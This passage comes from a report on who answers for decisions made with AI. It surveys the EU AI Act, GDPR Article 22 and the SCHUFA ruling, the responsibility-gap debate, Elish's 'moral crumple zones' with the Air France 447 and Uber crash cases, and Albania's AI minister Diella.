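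Neither a merger nor a national budget is on the list. If a finance ministry used a model to recommend cutting housing benefit by 10 per cent, the Act's rules on high-risk systems would not apply, although the cut would affect every claimant. They would apply to a program that decides whether an individual claimant is eligible. DW's article overstates the Act's reach when it suggests that a human must sign off every algorithm that influences public administration. Brojka points out that even procurement systems may escape the high-risk category, for example if they only prepare work that a person later reviews.

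Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has a similar scope. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include explicit consent, but even then the person can usually ask for human intervention. A decision to merge two companies is not about an identified person, even if it leads to 3,000 redundancies, but if a program then chooses which employees must go, Article 22 may protect each of them.

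In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to present an automated decision as mere advice. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. The court held that the agency's score counts as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when granting or refusing credit. The agency therefore cannot escape Article 22 of the GDPR just because a bank employee formally makes the choice. No equivalent rule applies to a board that draws strongly on a model's recommendation to buy a competitor.

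In September 2026, California also focused on individuals when it banned dismissals decided by AI alone. The ban would probably not have changed the outcome at Andon Market, where people reviewed the dismissal and carried it out. Such a rule is easy to satisfy if any human involvement counts, and evidence earlier in this report suggests that reviewers often approve what a machine proposes.

The White House accord of the same month covers company leadership, but only at companies that develop AI or make chips for it. On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The agreement concerns how these companies control their own AI, so it would not help the employees of a retailer that closed half its shops on a chatbot's advice.

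This gap has a reasonable explanation. A loan applicant has little power over a bank, while shareholders can already sue directors and voters can already remove a government. A law requiring a person to approve every merger would add nothing, because directors already have to approve them. But the existing rules don't ensure that the use of AI is disclosed. Scholars learned that ChatGPT had been used on their grants only because they sued. Shareholders and members of parliament can't ask good questions about a model's influence if nobody tells them one was used. A duty to disclose its use in major decisions would add little burden.

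### The responsibility gap

These laws assume that someone can fairly be held responsible for what an AI does. The philosopher Andreas Matthias challenged that assumption in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible for a machine if they know what it will do and can control it. The maker of a faulty toaster could have tested it, and a driver can steer. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. Matthias concluded that blaming either of them would be unjust and that there is nobody else to blame.

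He was writing long before chatbots, and most language models do not keep learning in the way he described, because their developers finish training them before release. But his argument depends on systems being unpredictable, and language models are. Zillow's forecasting errors and Luna's odd purchases surprised the people in charge.

The usual reply is that people who deploy a machine know it is unpredictable and are responsible for taking that risk. Someone who keeps a tiger can't foresee whom it will bite but still answers for the bite. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that complex technology does not inevitably create a gap, and that whether one appears depends on the practices people adopt, including whether they insist that someone remain responsible. The judge in the humanities case took a similar view when she refused to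 let the government shift the blame to ChatGPT.

This reply works well for liability, which can attach to whoever chose to use the system, but less well for blame. If a hospital tests a diagnostic program carefully and the program then makes a bizarre mistake, the hospital can owe the patient compensation even though nobody did anything wrong. Matthias is right that something is missing in such a case, because the patient may want to know who was at fault and there may be no answer. But accidents without AI can also leave nobody at fault, and we don't usually treat that as a reason not to run hospitals.

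For most strategic decisions, the gap is also narrower than Matthias's argument suggests. A board that asks a model about a merger can judge the recommendation before acting on it, so it doesn't need to predict the model's output. If the directors follow bad advice when careful directors would have noticed the flaw, they are to blame. The gap appears when an agent acts before anyone reviews its decision, or when the people approving a decision can't understand the reasoning behind it. A superhuman strategist could cause the second problem even if it only gave advice, because its best recommendations might be the ones its readers were least able to check.

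In a 2022 paper, John Danaher, another philosopher, argues that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. He considers tragic choices, where every option wrongs someone, and suggests that handing a few of them to machines could relieve people of a painful burden. A minister who has to decide which of two hospitals to close might be grateful. But if a machine decided, patients at the closed hospital would lose the person they could question, vote against or persuade to change her mind.

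### The moral crumple zone

Insisting that some human must answer risks holding the wrong person responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the nearest human operator of a highly automated system may take the blame for what happened, even if that person had little control over it. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

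One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with. They made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them poorly prepared and then required them to take over at a very difficult moment. Much of the public discussion focused on pilot error.

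The law can follow the same pattern. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. The safety driver had been watching a video on her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber, although federal investigators also criticised the company's safety culture. The driver was at fault, but her job was to watch a machine that nearly always worked and to react within seconds when it didn't, which people do badly.

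In an office, the crumple zone, meaning the person blamed for a decision they did not control, is more likely to be a reviewer than a chief executive. Michael McDonald came close to filling that role at the National Endowment for the Humanities. On paper, he was the accountable human that many AI policies call for, and the government argued in court that he had made the final decision, but DOGE's staff had overruled him.

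Officials can also shift blame onto the machine. A commentary by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, mentions a joke that Balkan governments will learn to "blame the bot" for unpopular decisions. Both tricks protect the people who chose the system and set its goals. Rama's decree guards against them better than his publicity did, since it gives responsibility to the person who wanted Diella and can switch it off.

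Diella, Albania's AI minister, has the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha, who has no power in the government. Bisha had agreed to lend them to the assistant on e-Albania, but she says she never agreed to play a minister. She told Reuters that she now faces online harassment, and that people in the street call her Diella and think she belongs to the government. She is suing for €1 million. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports that a court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella but let the case proceed.

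The planned procurement system could create more ordinary crumple zones. Bidders who object will be able to demand a manual review, so an official will have to confirm or reject the program's decision. It is fair to hold her responsible for the result if she has the original documents, enough time and the authority to reopen the tender. If she can only check the program's output against itself and sign, whoever designed her job is responsible.
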